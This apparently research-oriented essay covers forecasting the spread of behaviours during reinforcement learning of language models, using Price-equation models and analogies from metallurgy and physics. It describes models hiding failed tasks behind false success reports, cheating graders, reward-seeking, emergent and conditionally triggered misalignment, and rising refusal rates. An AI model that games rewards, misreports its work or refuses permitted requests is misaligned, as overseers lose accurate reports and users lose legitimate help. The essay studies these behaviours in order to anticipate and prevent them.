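A behaviour spreads if its g is positive, becomes rarer if g is negative, and stays about as common if g is near zero. Reflection measures p and g at the SFT checkpoint from a few dozen groups of scored answers. It fits κη to one completed run and reuses that value for later runs.

Reflection also has an equation for the average reward R, where σ is the standard deviation of rewards within a group:

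dR/dt = κη σ

Reward rises quickly while answers to the same prompt still differ in quality, and stops rising when they are all equally good. With κη fitted on a single run, Reflection used this equation to predict the gain in each component of the reward across 318 training runs. The predictions correlated with the actual gains at 0.79, compared with 0.46 for a simpler predictor, the best score the starting model reaches in several attempts. Squaring these correlations shows that the equation accounts for about 62% of the variation in gains and the simpler predictor for about 21%.

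This is a strong result for an equation with one fitted constant, but it concerns reward, not behaviour. For behaviours, Reflection reports that its equation predicted whether a given misbehaviour would grow or shrink under different reward functions. The company used such forecasts to choose filters and reward changes that reduced unnecessary formatting and templated answers. Predicting the direction of change helps someone choose between two rewards, but the laboratory also needs to predict its size, because its limit on hidden failures is only 2.5 times the starting rate.

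The 318 runs also don't test the factor p(1 − p), the part of the behaviour equation that matters most for uncommon behaviours. Suppose the reward is 1 for passing a test and 0 for failing it, and the behaviour is passing. At a pass rate of 10%, σ is 0.3, so the reward equation makes the pass rate climb by 0.3κη per batch. Passing earns 1/0.3, or 3.3, standard deviations more than failing, so the behaviour equation makes the log-odds climb by 2κη × 3.3 × 0.09 = 0.6κη. That raises the pass rate by only 0.054κη, less than a fifth as much. In log-odds, the reward equation becomes κηg, with no factor of p(1 − p). The 318 runs therefore support an equation in which rarity doesn't slow the growth of the odds, but the forecasts for misbehaviours used one in which it does.

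### Is behaviour already settled at the SFT checkpoint?

Reflection found that the prevalence of a behaviour can change dramatically during RL, so carefully testing the SFT checkpoint may not be enough. It still describes the checkpoint as informative, and cites two reports, on Gemini and on Olmo 3, which found that most of a model's safety-relevant behaviour is already in place after SFT.

These findings are compatible. In Reflection's equation, a behaviour hardly changes if the reward neither favours nor penalises it, or if it is very rare or almost universal. Most items on a broad safety test probably fit one of these cases, so averages over the test would change little even if a few behaviours changed a great deal, as reward-seeking did in the o3 run. The laboratory is concerned with one named behaviour, so the stability of most others is only mildly reassuring, and it should measure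 g for that behaviour before assuming anything about it.

### How much the closure matters

Write s for 2κηg. Two simple closures are then

dL/dt = s

dL/dt = s × p(1 − p)

The top line treats every answer with the behaviour alike and multiplies the behaviour's odds by the same amount in each batch. Ordinary natural selection works this way, because a gene that gives its carriers 10% more offspring becomes about 10% more common each generation, however rare it is. The bottom line is the Beam form, in which a behaviour that appears in few answers gets few chances to be reinforced.

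Under the constant-rate closure, the time to go from one prevalence to another is the change in L divided by s. Under the Beam form, it is the change in 2L + e^L − e^(−L), divided by s.

| Rise in prevalence | Constant rate | Beam form |
|---|---|---|
| 10% to 50% | 2.2/s | 13.3/s |
| 0.1% to 50% | 6.9/s | 1,013/s |

The two closures differ by a factor of six for a behaviour that starts at 10%, and by a factor of almost 150 for one that starts at 0.1%.

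In practice a laboratory would fit the learning constant to an earlier run, which removes some of this difference. Suppose that in the earlier run a behaviour with the same selective advantage rose from 10% to 50%. Both closures can reproduce this rise exactly, with different values of s, but they give different forecasts for hidden failures that start at 0.2% in a new run of the same length. The constant-rate closure multiplies the odds by nine, as before, and forecasts 1.8%, while the Beam form forecasts 0.205%. The laboratory's limit is 0.5%, so under the constant-rate closure it should not start the run, while under the Beam form it has almost nothing to worry about.

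Whether growth is closer to the Beam form or to the constant rate probably depends on how much different answers share parameters. In the small simulation by Soubki and colleagues, every answer to every prompt has its own parameter, which changes only when the model samples that answer. A rare answer therefore spreads slowly at first, as in the Beam form. In a neural network, an update that favours one answer also changes the probability of similar answers that the model didn't sample. If an update raises the probability of every instance of a behaviour together, including those not in the batch, growth may be closer to the constant rate.

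A fairly small experiment could distinguish the constant-rate closure from the Beam form. Researchers would use SFT to make copies of one model in which a harmless habit, such as ending with a proverb, appears in 1%, 5% or 20% of answers. They would add the same small bonus for the habit to each copy's reward and compare how fast the habit's log-odds grew over the first few updates. The constant-rate closure predicts equal growth in all the copies, while the Beam form predicts growth 16 times as fast at 20% as at 1%.

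### Why the starting point matters

The Beam form also affects which behaviour spreads when several earn the same reward. Suppose a model solves a type of problem by a shortcut in 8% of its answers and by the intended method in 2%, and fails in the rest. The grader can't distinguish the two methods and gives both a reward of 1. With constant-rate growth, the ratio between them stays at four to one, so when the model succeeds 99% of the time, it uses the shortcut in 79% of answers and the intended method in 20%. With Reflection's rule, the shortcut's log-weight initially grows four times as fast as the intended method's because the shortcut is four times as common. By the time the model reaches 99% success, it uses the shortcut in 98% of answers and the intended method in about 1%. The intended method would reach 98% instead if it had started at 8% and the shortcut at 2%.

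The research group Geodesic examines such "rich-get-richer" dynamics in *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*. Its work focuses on what it calls the pre-RL alignment checkpoint, the safety-relevant properties a model has from pretraining and SFT when heavy RL begins. If those dynamics are common in real runs, a modest change before RL can matter more than a large one during it. Small errors in measuring the starting point also grow, so a laboratory that mistakes 4% for 6% could wrongly predict which behaviour will dominate.

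Reflection used the same idea to train Beam to admit when it did not know an answer. The model rarely did so at first, which left RL with little to reinforce. Reflection therefore added an SFT set in which about two-thirds of the examples declined to answer and a third answered correctly. It then ran RL with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0.5 for declining and 0 for a wrong answer. Confident errors became less common, while accuracy on questions the model knew stayed roughly stable.

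*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) found a sharper version of this dependence. It used GRPO to train agents in a setting where they had to abandon a habitual action after it failed. When the starting model switched successfully too rarely, the old habit persisted. Above a threshold rate of success, the agent learned the new action and applied it decisively across different rules. Near the threshold, the outcome depended on chance. The paper attributes these results to a single switching mechanism that all the rules share, so a success on any rule strengthens switching on all of them.

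Near such a threshold, a single predicted prevalence could mislead the laboratory. If half the runs ended with hidden failures at 1% and half at 90%, the average of about 45% would describe none of them. The staff would need the probability of each outcome, and would learn little from one good run. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* also fitted one formula to 13 training recipes. The formula could predict a recipe between the others, but not one with a lower learning rate or a different model size. Reflection's learning constant may have similar limits, so a laboratory that changes its recipe should expect to refit it.

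### Varied training and reward-seeking

The equations so far describe one behaviour on one kind of task. A chat model trains on thousands of kinds of task, and some behaviours help on many of them. Reasoning about what the grader will reward is a plausible example, and *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to study when RL would favour it.

In the toy model, each answer comes either from reasoning about the reward (reward-seeking) or from a local habit that suits the particular task. Each approach has its own success rate, which improves with use. On a single task, reward-seeking can win either by succeeding more often from the start or by improving quickly enough to overtake the local habit before that habit becomes dominant. When there are many tasks, progress on one carries over to others, and more so if the tasks are similar. In the post's simulations, reward-seeking tends to win once training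 is varied enough, provided that its success rate is higher on average and its progress carries over at least as well as that of local habits. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more variety it needs, and the boundary between winning and losing is roughly a straight line on a plot with logarithmic scales.

Training on many tasks can favour a general strategy over local habits, because practice on one task also improves the strategy on the others. Suppose the improvement on every other task is 5% of that on the practised task, while a local habit doesn't carry over at all. If a laboratory uses a fixed number of updates on one task, both get the full benefit. If it divides those updates equally among 101 tasks, each local habit gets 1/101 of the practice. On each task, the general strategy gets the same 1/101 directly and the equivalent of another 5/101 from the other 100 tasks,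 so it improves six times as fast as the local habit.

Apollo Research later developed this way of thinking with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. Their framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, measures the separate training pressures on a trait, so that developers can change the cause of a misaligned trait instead of patching the result. The team tested it on several RL set-ups and models. The framework also predicts that more varied training, at the same total compute, favours strategies that work across many environments, such as reward-seeking.

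If that prediction is right, the usual fix for an agent that has learned to run right instead of collecting the coin could create another problem. The fix is to vary the levels until running right no longer works, but the same variety would also help a strategy such as "work out what this grader rewards and do that", which works on every level. A laboratory might remove many small misunderstandings but produce one general motive that is harder to detect.

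The argument needs reward-seeking to have some advantage over simply being good at the tasks, and it may not have one. A commenter on *Physics of RL* pointed out that skills carry a penalty, so training would not favour reward-seeking if it only works by drawing on local skills that the model could develop directly. Another observed that arithmetic also generalises well across tasks, so varied training favours useful general skills as well as reward-seeking. The toy model also leaves out any carry-over between the two approaches on the same task, which its author calls unrealistic. The author recommends starting with small models in which researchers can set the advantage and the carry-over, and then testing whether reward-seeking can spread from a lower starting level when training is more varied. Researchers could then run a more realistic test by applying the method that measured reward-seeking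 in o3 to two RL runs of equal length, one with ten kinds of task and one with a thousand.

### When the selective advantage changes

Every forecast that takes g from the SFT checkpoint assumes that g will stay roughly the same. The arithmetic experiment gives a reason to doubt this. If suggestions are right half the time and the model alone gets 30% of questions right, following the suggestion earns 0.2 more on average than answering alone. If the model improves to 60%, following the suggestion earns 0.1 less. The advantage changes sign even though the reward has not changed.

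An advantage can also appear during training. To train a model to admit ignorance, Reflection first tried a five-level reward that scored hedged wrong answers above confident wrong ones. The judge inferred confidence from the wording, and the model learned to exploit this. The starting model may have written too few answers that exploited this for anyone to measure their reward before training.

Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, studied a much subtler kind of advantage. A small student model wrote lists of invented words or of numbers. A judge, made from the same base model, had a built-in preference for one animal and scored each list by the probability it assigned to that list. The student saw nothing from the judge except these scores. Kim and Choi compared pairs of runs that differed only in the judge's preferred animal. In 17 of the 46 valid combinations of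 student, judge, material and animals, they established that the student's preference had moved toward its judge's animal. When they removed the part of the reward on which the two judges differed, the effect disappeared. The shifts were small. A typical one changed the relative likelihood of the two animals' names by about 7% between the paired runs, and in several of the established cases the student's sampled choices hardly changed.

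In Kim and Choi's account of a single update, which closely resembles the Price equation, the preference shifts according to the covariance between the judge's score for a list and how much learning that list would move the preference. They measured the alignment between these two quantities at the start of each run. It helped predict where a preference would spread, since transfer rarely occurred where the alignment was near zero, but it poorly predicted how far the preference would move. For a pair of judges who preferred otters and beavers, the alignment was nearly three times as strong as for a pair who preferred sloths and lemurs, but the shift was only a third as large.

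The alignment did not always last, either. Kim and Choi recorded cases in which it reversed during training, and another in which the judge's scores barely reflected its preference at first but showed it more clearly as the student changed. A forecast with fixed coefficients can be badly wrong in such a run. For example, if the odds of a behaviour double every 500 updates at the start, a constant coefficient predicts a sixteenfold rise after 2,000 updates. But if the advantage keeps its size and changes sign at update 1,000, the odds are back at their starting value by update 2,000.

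The same thing happens with rewards less artificial than the lists and animals. *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (2026) studies changes to a reward model, a network that scores answers in place of a person. After one change to the reward for headers, the model's response matched the forecast early in training but was two to three times the forecast by update 200. Another forecast ranked the experiments by a quantity the paper calls "rent". By updates 160 to 200 the ranking had reversed, with a rank correlation of −0.77, although the forecast of how much formatting the model would produce still held. How long a fixed coefficient stays accurate therefore depends on what it is used to predict, and in this case some lasted less than a tenth of the 3,000 updates in the laboratory's planned run.

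The simplest remedy is to measure g again about every hundred updates. Scoring a few dozen groups of answers takes very little compute compared with RL, but the laboratory wouldn't have the later measurements when deciding whether to start. It would need an equation for how g changes, like the one for back stress in metals. The arithmetic case suggests how one might be built. The benefit of following a suggestion is the suggestion's accuracy minus the model's own, and Reflection's reward equation could forecast how the model's own accuracy will rise. A forecaster could then predict when following suggestions would stop helping. Nobody has yet shown that this works for a behaviour as complicated as hiding a failure.

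### What exactly is being selected?

All of this requires deciding which answers count as showing the behaviour. The Price equation holds however the answers are divided, even by whether they have an odd or even number of letters, so a good fit can't show that a division is sensible. The choice of division can also change the sign of g in a forecast.

Suppose the laboratory's model writes eight answers to one programming task. Four pass the tests and report success. Of the four that fail, three admit it and one claims success. The grader gives a reward of 1 for passing the tests and 0 for failing, whatever the answer reports. If the staff treat "hidden failure" as the behaviour, its reward is 0, while the other seven answers average 0.57. The standard deviation is 0.5, so g is about −1.1 and the staff would forecast that hidden failures will become rarer. If they instead treat "reports success"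 as the behaviour, the five answers that do so average 0.8 and the other three average 0, so g is +1.6 and reports of success should spread. A model that learned to report success regardless of the tests would hide more failures, even though no hidden failure was ever rewarded.

The correct forecast depends on what the update strengthens inside the network. With the same eight rewards, the update could strengthen a careful sequence of solving the task, checking the result and reporting it, or just a tendency to end confidently.

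A category can also mix behaviours that respond differently to training, such as honest mistakes and deliberate concealment. Suppose a model hides 2% of its failures, 1.8% by mistake and 0.2% deliberately. Every 500 updates, the odds of hiding a failure by mistake halve and the odds of hiding one deliberately double. The total falls to about 1.3% after the first 500 updates but reaches 3.3% by update 2,000, with nearly all of it deliberate. Extrapolating from the initial fall would have predicted 0.4%.

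Betley (2026), in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, argues that alignment research needs a vocabulary that better matches how training works. Betley proposes the cognitive pattern as the unit, meaning a computation in the model that influences its behaviour, perhaps only in certain contexts. A pattern's influence depends on how differently the model would act without it, and can grow or shrink during training. By this standard, "ends on a confident note" could be a pattern, while "hidden failure" is a result that several patterns can produce. The definition seems right for the purpose, but it doesn't include a method for finding where a pattern begins and ends in a network.

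*Slouching Towards Interpretability* (CarolusRenniusVitellius, 2026) argues that the main problem is how to tell one circuit from another, because the evolutionary picture of training makes very different predictions depending on what counts as a circuit. CarolusRenniusVitellius used to regard circuits, connected groups of features that carry out some computation, as the units that training selects, and assumed that someone would later work out how to separate them. The essay suggests looking for things that training strengthens or weakens together and treating those as the units.

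The Price equation offers a way to try this for behaviours. After each of the first fifty updates, the staff could calculate ω for a fixed collection of old answers, including hidden failures, admitted failures and genuine successes. If hidden failures gained probability along with the successes, the update would be strengthening something those answers share, such as confidently reporting success, and the staff should base their forecast on the advantage of reporting success. If hidden failures lost probability along with the admitted failures, "hidden failure" would be a reasonable unit, at least for that run.

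## Connecting the levels, from training data to behaviour in use

The equations for how a behaviour spreads during RL cover only the training run. But the laboratory's limit is on the number of serious cases a year in which the model hides a failure and a customer suffers as a result. To predict that number from a reward function, the staff have to join several different kinds of model, and errors in each one carry over to the next. Engineers face the same task when they predict how a finished part will behave from the behaviour of its atoms, and they have two main ways of doing it.

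### Joining models of a metal

In *hierarchical coupling*, the finer model runs first and supplies numbers to the coarser one. Take a copper rod that has to hold up a load. Calculations on atoms give the metal's stiffness and the length of one slip step. Simulations of individual dislocations use these to estimate the coefficient α in the Taylor relation, which gives a shear strength of 37 MPa at a density of 10¹⁴ per square metre. The rod's grains point in all directions, and a model of many such grains shows that the rod yields at about 3.06 times the shear strength, or 113 MPa. If its cross-section is 50 square millimetres, it begins to stretch permanently at about 5,700 newtons, the weight of some 580 kilograms. (This leaves out the extra strength that grain boundaries provide.)

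Scale separation lets each model pass just one or two numbers to the level above, so nobody has to simulate every atom in the rod. Errors pass up too, but some shrink. A 10% error in α causes a 10% error in the load, but an error of a factor of two in the density changes the load by a factor of only 1.4, because strength depends on the square root of the density.

This doesn't work at the tip of a crack. The load on the whole part determines which atomic bonds break, and the broken bonds change how the part carries its load, so the two models can't be run one after the other. *Concurrent coupling* runs them together. The quasicontinuum method, introduced by Tadmor, Ortiz and Phillips in 1996, tracks every atom near the crack. Further away, it tracks a few representative atoms and assumes that those in between move smoothly with them.

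Joining the two models can create errors that neither produces alone. In an undeformed crystal the total force on every atom is zero, but the original method gave false forces, called *ghost forces*, on atoms near the boundary between the two regions. This happens even in a single row of atoms where each interacts with its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. In the fine region, an atom's energy depends on where its second-nearest neighbours are, while in the coarse region it depends only on how stretched the row is at that point. Near the boundary, the forces between second-nearest neighbours therefore don't cancel, and a false force acts on each of four atoms, half as strong as the force between one such pair. One remedy is to calculate the ghost forces in the undeformed crystal and subtract them.

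A forecast of training could have a similar fault. Suppose the staff use an equation to predict the rate of hidden failures during the RL run, and replace its value with a fresh measurement every few hundred updates. The equation tracks the rate on training prompts, which is 0.25%, but the measurement uses a separate test set, on which the same checkpoint hides 0.4% of failures. Switching to the measured value looks like a 60% rise even though the model hasn't changed, and the equation's later predictions start from the higher rate. The staff could prevent this by measuring one checkpoint on both sets of prompts and correcting for the difference.

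### The chain for a network, and its errors

A laboratory that must forecast before a training run can only use hierarchical coupling, because there is no run yet to couple to. The chain from training data to behaviour in use then has at least three links.

| Link | What goes in | What it must deliver |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Starting checkpoint, data and reward | The state variables at the end of the run, with an error range for each |
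| Context | Those state variables | How often the model hides a failure in each kind of situation |
| Use | Those rates, and how people use the model | Serious cases per year |

Most of the theory so far, including Apollo Research's Trait Selection Decomposition, concerns the training link.

Suppose each link is uncertain by a factor of two. If the errors are independent, the squares of their logarithms add, and the total is

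exp(√3 × ln 2) ≈ 3.3

If all three errors are in the same direction, they multiply to a factor of eight. The laboratory's forecast of 0.25% hidden failures implies 50 serious cases a year, against a limit of 100. With an uncertainty factor of 3.3, the true number could be anywhere from 15 to 166, and with a factor of eight, from 6 to 400. To keep the combined error within a factor of two, each link must be accurate to a factor of about 1.5 if the errors are independent, or 1.26 if they are all in the same direction.

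Estimates for different links will err in the same direction if they share a flaw. The staff might use one set of contrived coding tasks to estimate how much training rewards hiding a failure, how often the model hides one and how much damage this causes. If failures on those tasks are easier to spot than failures on customers' real projects, all three estimates will probably be too low. Collecting separate data for each link costs more, but it prevents one bad test set from biasing all three estimates.

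### From one training stage to the next

The training link itself has several stages, since RL starts from what pretraining and SFT produced. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* models a small student through all three stages. In pretraining, a simple network is trained on N unlabelled examples, each a list of D numbers, and learns which directions in the data carry most of the signal. Later stages use only those directions and can't change them. SFT then corrects the student's individual decisions, using labels that are sometimes wrong. RL uses the all-or-nothing reward from Patel and colleagues' earlier model.

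Pretraining sets a limit on everything that follows. With the settings that the paper mostly uses, and plenty of data, the lowest error that any later stage can reach is roughly

0.032/√(N/D)

so four times as much pretraining data halves it. SFT affects how quickly RL gets started. If SFT has raised the student's accuracy on single decisions to 80%, it gets 12 in a row right about once in 15 episodes instead of almost never, and the long initial plateau largely disappears. The paper found the same pattern in OLMo-2 1B, a language model with about a billion weights, on school mathematics problems. After some SFT its reward rose quickly during RL, but without SFT it stayed near zero at first.

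SFT can also pass on errors in its labels. In one version of the model, if 5% of the labels are wrong, the student still gets about 14% of decisions wrong after long SFT, even with excellent pretraining. RL in this model has no label noise, so the noisier the SFT labels, the more of the computing budget should go to RL.

An extension with several separate skills comes closest to the laboratory's question. In it, RL strengthened the skills the task used, while the unused ones got slightly worse at first but were not lost. This would be mildly reassuring if honest reporting were a skill mathematics and programming don't use. But hiding a failure could also be a skill, and if the reward made it useful, RL would strengthen it under the same equations.

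The model's networks have a single layer, its decisions don't affect one another, and its comparison with OLMo-2 covers only the curve's shape, since the equations did not produce the language model's actual curve. There is some evidence that one kind of quantity persists across the training stages of a real model. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) extracted directions for four character traits from early pretraining checkpoints of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model. These directions still steered the fully trained chat model. Later training mainly strengthened or weakened the traits, and most of the weakening happened during DPO. A forecaster could therefore define such a variable once and follow it through every stage, but would still need an equation for its strength.

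### When narrow training spreads

The context link fails most dramatically in *emergent misalignment*, where training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour leads to bad behaviour in unrelated situations. Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that GPT-4o began to praise Nazis and give dangerous medical advice after they fine-tuned it on examples in which the assistant wrote insecure code without warning the user. Later that year, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found a similar effect in RL, where models that learned to cheat on the company's own coding tasks also misbehaved on unrelated tests. The laboratory has reason to worry about this because it plans to train on programming problems.

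At the UK AI Security Institute, Golechha and colleagues repeated the Anthropic experiment with two Olmo and two gpt-oss models. They told the models about three ways to cheat, either in a prompt that also asked them not to use these cheats or through about 70,000 invented documents. They then trained the models with RL on programming problems where all three cheats worked. With the prompts, all four models learned to cheat under most settings. With the documents alone, both Olmo models learned to cheat and neither gpt-oss model did.

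The wider misalignment was much less consistent. In the Olmo runs that used documents, the average misalignment rate over several tests was between 6% and 13%. Much of this came from a single test, in which the model can frame a colleague. Two runs of the 7-billion-weight model that differed only in their random seed framed the colleague in 65% and 39% of cases. These rates differ by a factor of 1.7, so chance alone could produce a larger error than the laboratory's error budget allows for a link. When the researchers combined documents and prompts, gpt-oss-120b learned to cheat, but its average misalignment rate fell.

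A low average rate of misaligned answers can also hide the problem. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the training data was insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to under 0.4% of the standard questions. They then added an instruction to fill in a template formatted as a Python string, which resembles the training data. With this instruction, a model trained on only 20% insecure code gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time. In another experiment, a fifth of the training examples were recipes for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were safe recipes without fish. The model behaved well when a user was bored on a road trip, but gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

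The laboratory therefore needs a rate for each context, and the overall rate is

rate in use = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …

where w is the share of conversations in a context and p is the rate there. If one conversation in fifty contained something like the Python template, that context alone would add about 0.45% to the overall rate. A test set without such prompts would show almost nothing. More ordinary training afterwards doesn't reliably solve this, since Dubiński and colleagues still found the hidden behaviour after 10,000 further examples of helpful and honest conversation.

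### Good behaviour can spread too

The same kind of spread can also be beneficial. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, June 2026) describes an experiment at OpenAI in which 5% of the RL data rewarded traits such as truthfulness, openness to correction and caution about risk, and the other 95% was standard. Compared with a model given the same amount of training on standard data alone, the new model did better on 44 of 53 separate evaluations and clearly worse on three. Its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher.

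In their strictest test, which restricted the special data to conversations about health, the resulting model improved on 17 of 19 evaluations. On impossible programming tasks, where the only way to pass is to cheat, its score for not cheating rose from 0.136 to 0.400. These tasks are close to the laboratory's situation, in which a model can't complete a task and has to respond in some way.

In a control experiment, Jagadeesh and colleagues trained another model on the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness. This model did not improve significantly on any of ten representative evaluations, while the model trained with the beneficial reward improved significantly on seven. The gains therefore depended on which answers earned the reward, not just on the topic of the conversations.

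Some of the improvement may be excess caution. The model refused 23.9% of requests in the alignment evaluations, up from 13.2%, and 2.7% of everyday requests, up from 1.5%. It still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations when the researchers counted only cases where neither model refused. The average gain was 3.6 points on the 16 evaluations built from real user data. Those evaluations cover different behaviours from the rest, so the smaller gain doesn't prove that the benefit shrinks in real use, but a laboratory would be unwise to forecast the full 9.1 points.

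Later harmful training also did less damage to the beneficial model. After fine-tuning on bad medical advice, its score on one set of alignment questions fell by 0.07, compared with 0.46 for a model that had not been through RL. This comparison does not rule out that ordinary RL would give the same protection.

### What carries over from small models to large ones

Testing a dataset or reward on a small model first is the least compute-intensive way to find out whether it will cause problems. Engineers can use scaling laws to extrapolate the loss from small runs, but the evidence is much less encouraging for emergent misalignment.

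Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets known to cause it. They then measured eight kinds of bad behaviour on prompts from outside the training domain. For each kind, with a rate of r before training and r′ afterwards, they calculated

shift = (r′ − r)/(1 − r)

so a rise from 50% to 70% counts as 0.4. Averaged over behaviours and datasets, the shifts ranged from 0.001 to 0.565, with no clear relation to size. Gemma 3 scored 0.217 with 4 billion weights and 0.220 with 12 billion. Qwen3 scored 0.236 with 8 billion and 0.197 with 32 billion. The much newer Qwen3.8, with 27 billion, hardly changed at all.

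Within a family, then, a small model was a fair guide to the larger one's average, although this rests on only two families. Between families or generations, it could be very misleading. Qwen3.8's result may come from its unusual design, which meant that the fine-tuning method adjusted the attention part of only 16 of its 64 layers. If so, the result reflects the match between method and model, and is weak evidence of how well Qwen3.8 would withstand other kinds of training. Domingues and colleagues trained each combination only once, so they can't say how much the scores would vary between seeds.

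The effect of model size can reverse depending on the training set-up. In the experiments of Golechha and colleagues, the smaller Olmo model was more misaligned than the larger one when the cheats came from documents, at 10–13% compared with about 6%. When the cheats came from prompts, the smaller model's most misaligned runs reached about 4%, while the larger model's most misaligned run reached 6.4%. A laboratory that tried only one set-up on a small model could easily draw the wrong conclusion about larger models.

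The average shift can also hide a large shift in one behaviour. Gemma 4, for example, had a low average of 0.079 but a shift of 0.425 in deception. The usual measure of emergent misalignment, the share of bad answers to eight general questions, tracked the average shift well across the 104 fine-tuned models (rank correlation 0.84) but explained only 28% of the variation in deception. Deception was already common on the deception prompts before fine-tuning, at 46% to 70%, so a large shift can reflect a modest rise. Even so, a laboratory that cares about hidden failures should measure deception directly in its small model, and choose one from the same family with the same training method.

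### What would have predicted the spread?

Training loss is the simplest of several quantities that might have warned a forecaster. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that in most cases the better a model had learned its narrow bad dataset, the more broadly misaligned it became. They tried several learning-rate schedules on one dataset and found no meaningful exception in which the model learned the narrow task without becoming broadly misaligned. But the loss also falls when a model learns good data, so a forecaster can't tell from it whether the model will generalise harmfully.

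Zhang and colleagues also recorded the model's internal activity on each test question before fine-tuning and used it to predict how harmless the answers would be afterwards. The predictions explained 20–50% of the variation between questions. Fitting the predictor required scores from a model that had already finished fine-tuning, so the method could estimate scores for untested questions but could not forecast a new run. In a separate analysis, questions on which the model's internal activity overlapped more with its activity on the training prompts tended to shift in a more similar direction. This fits the fish experiment, since a fishing trip is presumably closer to a fish recipe than a road trip is.

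Overlap between prompts can suggest where a change will spread, but not whether it will be good or bad. The control experiment at OpenAI used identical conversations with two different rewards and got different results. A better variable would therefore include the rewarded answers. Let J be the average reward in training and L the log-odds of hiding a failure in some context. One small RL step with learning rate η changes L by approximately

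ΔL ≈ η ∇J · ∇L

where ∇ again means the direction in which a quantity rises fastest. If the two directions point the same way, training for reward also makes hidden failures more likely in that context. The staff could estimate this at the SFT checkpoint for a long list of contexts, before paying for the run.

It might still miss the problem, because the directions can change. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) argues that fine-tuning may start out at right angles to the directions that damage safety, then bend towards them because the loss is curved. Call such a direction v, the initial gradient of the fine-tuning loss g, and the matrix of curvatures H. After a training time t, the movement along v is approximately

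−t(v · g) + ½t²(v · Hg)

If v and g are at right angles, the first term is zero and the movement starts very small. But it grows with the square of time, so a run ten times as long produces a hundred times as much movement, at least while the approximation holds. A laboratory that checked only the first few updates would see almost no movement. To calculate the second term, it would need to know v, and nobody has yet identified such a direction for hidden failures.

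A warning might also come during the run. According to *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (2026), Arnold and Lörch found in 2025 that the size of the gradient peaks well before the change in behaviour appears. Staff could use such a peak to decide when to stop and test, though mathematicians have not yet proved how long the delay should be in this kind of fine-tuning. The 104 models of Domingues and colleagues would be good for comparing all these candidates. Researchers could calculate each one from the starting models and datasets, or from early training, and see which best ranks the measured shifts in deception.

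### Deciding which details to drop

Each link between levels leaves something out, and the fish experiment shows how much damage ignoring a detail can do. Physicists use *renormalisation* to decide systematically what they can safely ignore. They repeatedly average over the finest details, rewrite the description at the coarser scale, and check which quantities become more or less important.

A row of small magnets gives a simple example. Each points up or down and tends to agree with its neighbours. With a coupling of strength K and no outside field, the correlation between neighbours is tanh K, which is 0.76 for K = 1. Now average over every second magnet. The remaining ones behave like a new row with a weaker coupling K′, where

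tanh K′ = (tanh K)²

The correlation between neighbours falls to 0.58, then to 0.34 and 0.11 in the next two rounds. Physicists call a quantity that shrinks like this *irrelevant*. A weak outside field that favours "up" nearly doubles in effective strength in the first round, so it is *relevant*, and a coarse description has to include it.

*Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* proposed in February 2026 to adapt this method to neural networks. A scheme would start with a set of features, a measure of scale, and a behaviour that must stay the same within a stated tolerance. It would return a smaller set of features, ranked by how much they matter for that behaviour, and a limit on the combined influence of the features it dropped. For the laboratory, the limit might be that the dropped features can't change the rate of hidden failures by more than 0.1 percentage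 points. Current interpretability methods offer no such guarantee.

The proposal points to suggestive patterns, such as a "scientist" feature in a small sparse autoencoder that may split into features for Einstein, Turing and others in a larger autoencoder, much as a physicist sees finer detail at higher resolution. But the paper leaves its two main products, a toy model of how features combine across scales and a general tool for real networks, to future work. It also doesn't calculate a limit on the influence of dropped features for any real language model.

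One obstacle is again the lack of an agreed measure of distance in a network. Distance could mean how far apart words are in a text, how much inputs differ or something else, and a poor choice could mix important features with trivial ones. The method may also be unable to deal with the behaviours that matter for safety. In an earlier roadmap, the research organisation PIBBSS said it was unclear whether notions such as deception arise naturally in a network's internal representations, or whether renormalisation could reliably detect them if they do.

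Another risk described in the proposal comes from *dangerously irrelevant* features, which shrink under averaging but still affect large-scale behaviour. The association between fish and poison might be an example. It would contribute almost nothing to the average over ordinary prompts, so ranking features by their average effect would lead the staff to drop it and then underestimate the harm in the context of a fishing trip. To check for this, they could remove the supposedly unimportant features from a checkpoint and measure the change in behaviour separately for each context, including contexts that resemble unusual parts of the training data. The check would miss any context they did not think to test, and few people would think to include fishing trips when testing a chat model.

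## Testing the theory by blind prediction

A theory that links training data to harm in use has many constants, and with enough constants people can fit almost any past run. Engineers guard against this by distinguishing three kinds of check. *Verification* means checking that a program solves its equations correctly. *Calibration* means choosing the constants so that the solutions match some measurements. *Validation* means predicting measurements that were not used in the calibration.

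In the equation for dislocation density in copper, storage and recovery balance when ρ = (k₁/k₂)², which gives a strength of 74 MPa with the constants used earlier. A program that levels off at 90 MPa with those constants has a bug, which an engineer can find without testing any copper. To calibrate the equation, the engineer pulls a piece of copper and picks the k₁ and k₂ that best fit the measured curve. The equation will then match later pulls and may seem well tested. But its prediction will be too high if the engineer reverses the load, because it has no variable for direction. The two closures for a spreading behaviour carry the same risk, since both can fit one run perfectly and still give very different predictions for the next.

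Trying many equations can also make a poor one look good. Suppose researchers hold back five runs and check whether an equation correctly predicts a rise or a fall in each. An equation no better than a coin toss has a 1 in 32 chance of getting all five right. If the researchers try 20 such equations and report the best, there is a 47% chance that it got all five right. To avoid this, they have to fix their predictions before anyone knows the results, as materials engineers have done several times.

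### The Sandia Fracture Challenges

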